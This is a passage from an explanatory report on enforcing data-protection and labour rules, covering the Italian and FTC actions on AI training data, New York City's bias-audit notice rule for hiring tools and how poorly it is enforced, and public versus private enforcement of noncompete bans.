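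In December 2024 Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public notice campaign on television, radio, newspapers and the internet, explaining how ChatGPT uses people's data and how they can object. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the decision in March 2026.

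In the United States, which has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has mostly acted against companies that broke their promises. Its strongest remedy is to make a company delete the model as well as the data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. The FTC had alleged that Everalbum misled users about its facial recognition feature and kept photos from deactivated accounts. In 2026 the FTC reportedly reached a settlement, with no fine, with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to an AI company in 2014.

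A company's notice can be useful even if no user reads it, because the FTC can hold the company to a statement that it will not train on certain data. But a company can avoid this risk by promising less. Under American law, a platform that openly announces training by default faces much less risk of FTC action than one that trains in secret.

The European cases don't have that weakness, because the GDPR requires a legal ground for processing personal data however the notice is worded. But legitimate interest is a flexible ground, and a court in Cologne accepted Meta's use of it. Regulators have therefore delayed training and improved opt-outs more often than they have stopped training permanently.

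### New York City's missing notices

A duty to notify people needs enforcement too. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants at least ten business days before using a tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. The rule covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether theirs do. Some didn't use such tools at all. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is exempt or ignoring its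 duty.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the rule, had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Three quarters of the test calls the auditors made to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the department.

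One would expect few complaints. An applicant who gets no notice has no reason to think that a tool was involved, and to complain would also have to know about the rule and which department enforces it. The department relied on applicants to realize that a required notice was missing. An agency that works this way loses its main advantage, because its work depends on the same scarce attention as the notices do.

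The auditors found 17 possible cases among companies the department had already reviewed, so the department could probably improve its reviews at little expense. An inspector who looks only at websites still cannot see which tools an employer uses. A register of employers that use such tools would help, as would a requirement to explain in writing why a tool is exempt.

The same lesson applies to replicas and AI training. An inspector can ask a modelling agency for its consent forms, and anyone can read a platform's opt-out page. It is much harder to check whether a developer has excluded the posts of people who objected, because the company holds the evidence.

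### Budgets, delays and elections

Agencies can pursue only some of the possible cases, and a small agency may not be able to afford the staff to examine how a model was trained. This is probably one reason agencies prefer settlements, in which the company promises to improve its notices and the agency avoids years of litigation.

Delay does more damage with AI training than with contract terms. An agency that removes a noncompete after two years still frees the worker from then on, but if it takes that long to find that a company trained on data without a legal ground, the model already exists, and deleting it would be a much more drastic step than stopping the training in advance. The Irish intervention in 2024 was effective mainly because it came before Meta had started training.

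Policy can also change with the government. In 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that would have banned most noncompetes nationwide and required employers to tell workers that their existing clauses were void. A federal court in Texas blocked it before it took effect, and the FTC, under new leadership, dropped its appeal in September 2025. Wilf-Townsend also describes a 2023 memorandum in which the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board, another federal agency, argued that offering most noncompetes broke labour law. Her successor withdrew it in February 2025.

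California's ban survived because the state legislature had passed it. A penalty written into a statute is harder to undo than an agency's rule, although an agency can still decline to impose the penalty. In Europe, the Digital Omnibus could name AI development as a legitimate interest, which would narrow what data protection authorities can object to.

### Private and collective suits

Private suits can help when an agency is slow or uninterested. Workers have used California's laws this way in lawsuits such as *Hall v. CVS Health Corporation*, a proposed class action against the pharmacy chain. In January 2026 a federal court allowed two former managers of a mortgage company to pursue claims under section 16600.5, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). People whose own losses are small can afford such cases because they may recover their legal fees.

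*Employers Beware* (Berman, Vail and colleagues, 2025) attributes the recent wave of suits to the potentially large penalties. It cites a proposed class action against the eyewear company Oakley over letters it allegedly did not send. The lead plaintiff started work in April 2024, two months after the letters were due, so under the wording of the law he was probably not entitled to one. He may have a better claim that his contract should not have included the clause.

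Workers who sue face obstacles that state lawyers don't. Vaquill points out that private plaintiffs can sue under the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property, and that the $2,500 penalty is available only in suits on behalf of the people of California. A worker who turned down a job because of a void clause may find it hard to prove what the job would have paid.

Cheng, Guttel and Procaccia suggest that courts award extra damages to the few people who do sue, to cover the losses of those who don't. If a void waiver stops two of three injured people from suing over losses of $10,000 each, the court would add $20,000 in punitive damages to the third person's $10,000, so that the company pays for all three. Wilf-Townsend objects that courts usually can't know how many people a clause discouraged. In the rare case that someone does sue, the company could also settle before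 a court sets the amount.

Many American contracts also require private arbitration and forbid class actions, which keeps small claims out of court. These clauses don't bind public agencies, so Wilf-Townsend gives agencies the main role in enforcement and prefers penalties based on how many contracts contained the void term. Agencies can get that number from the company's own records.
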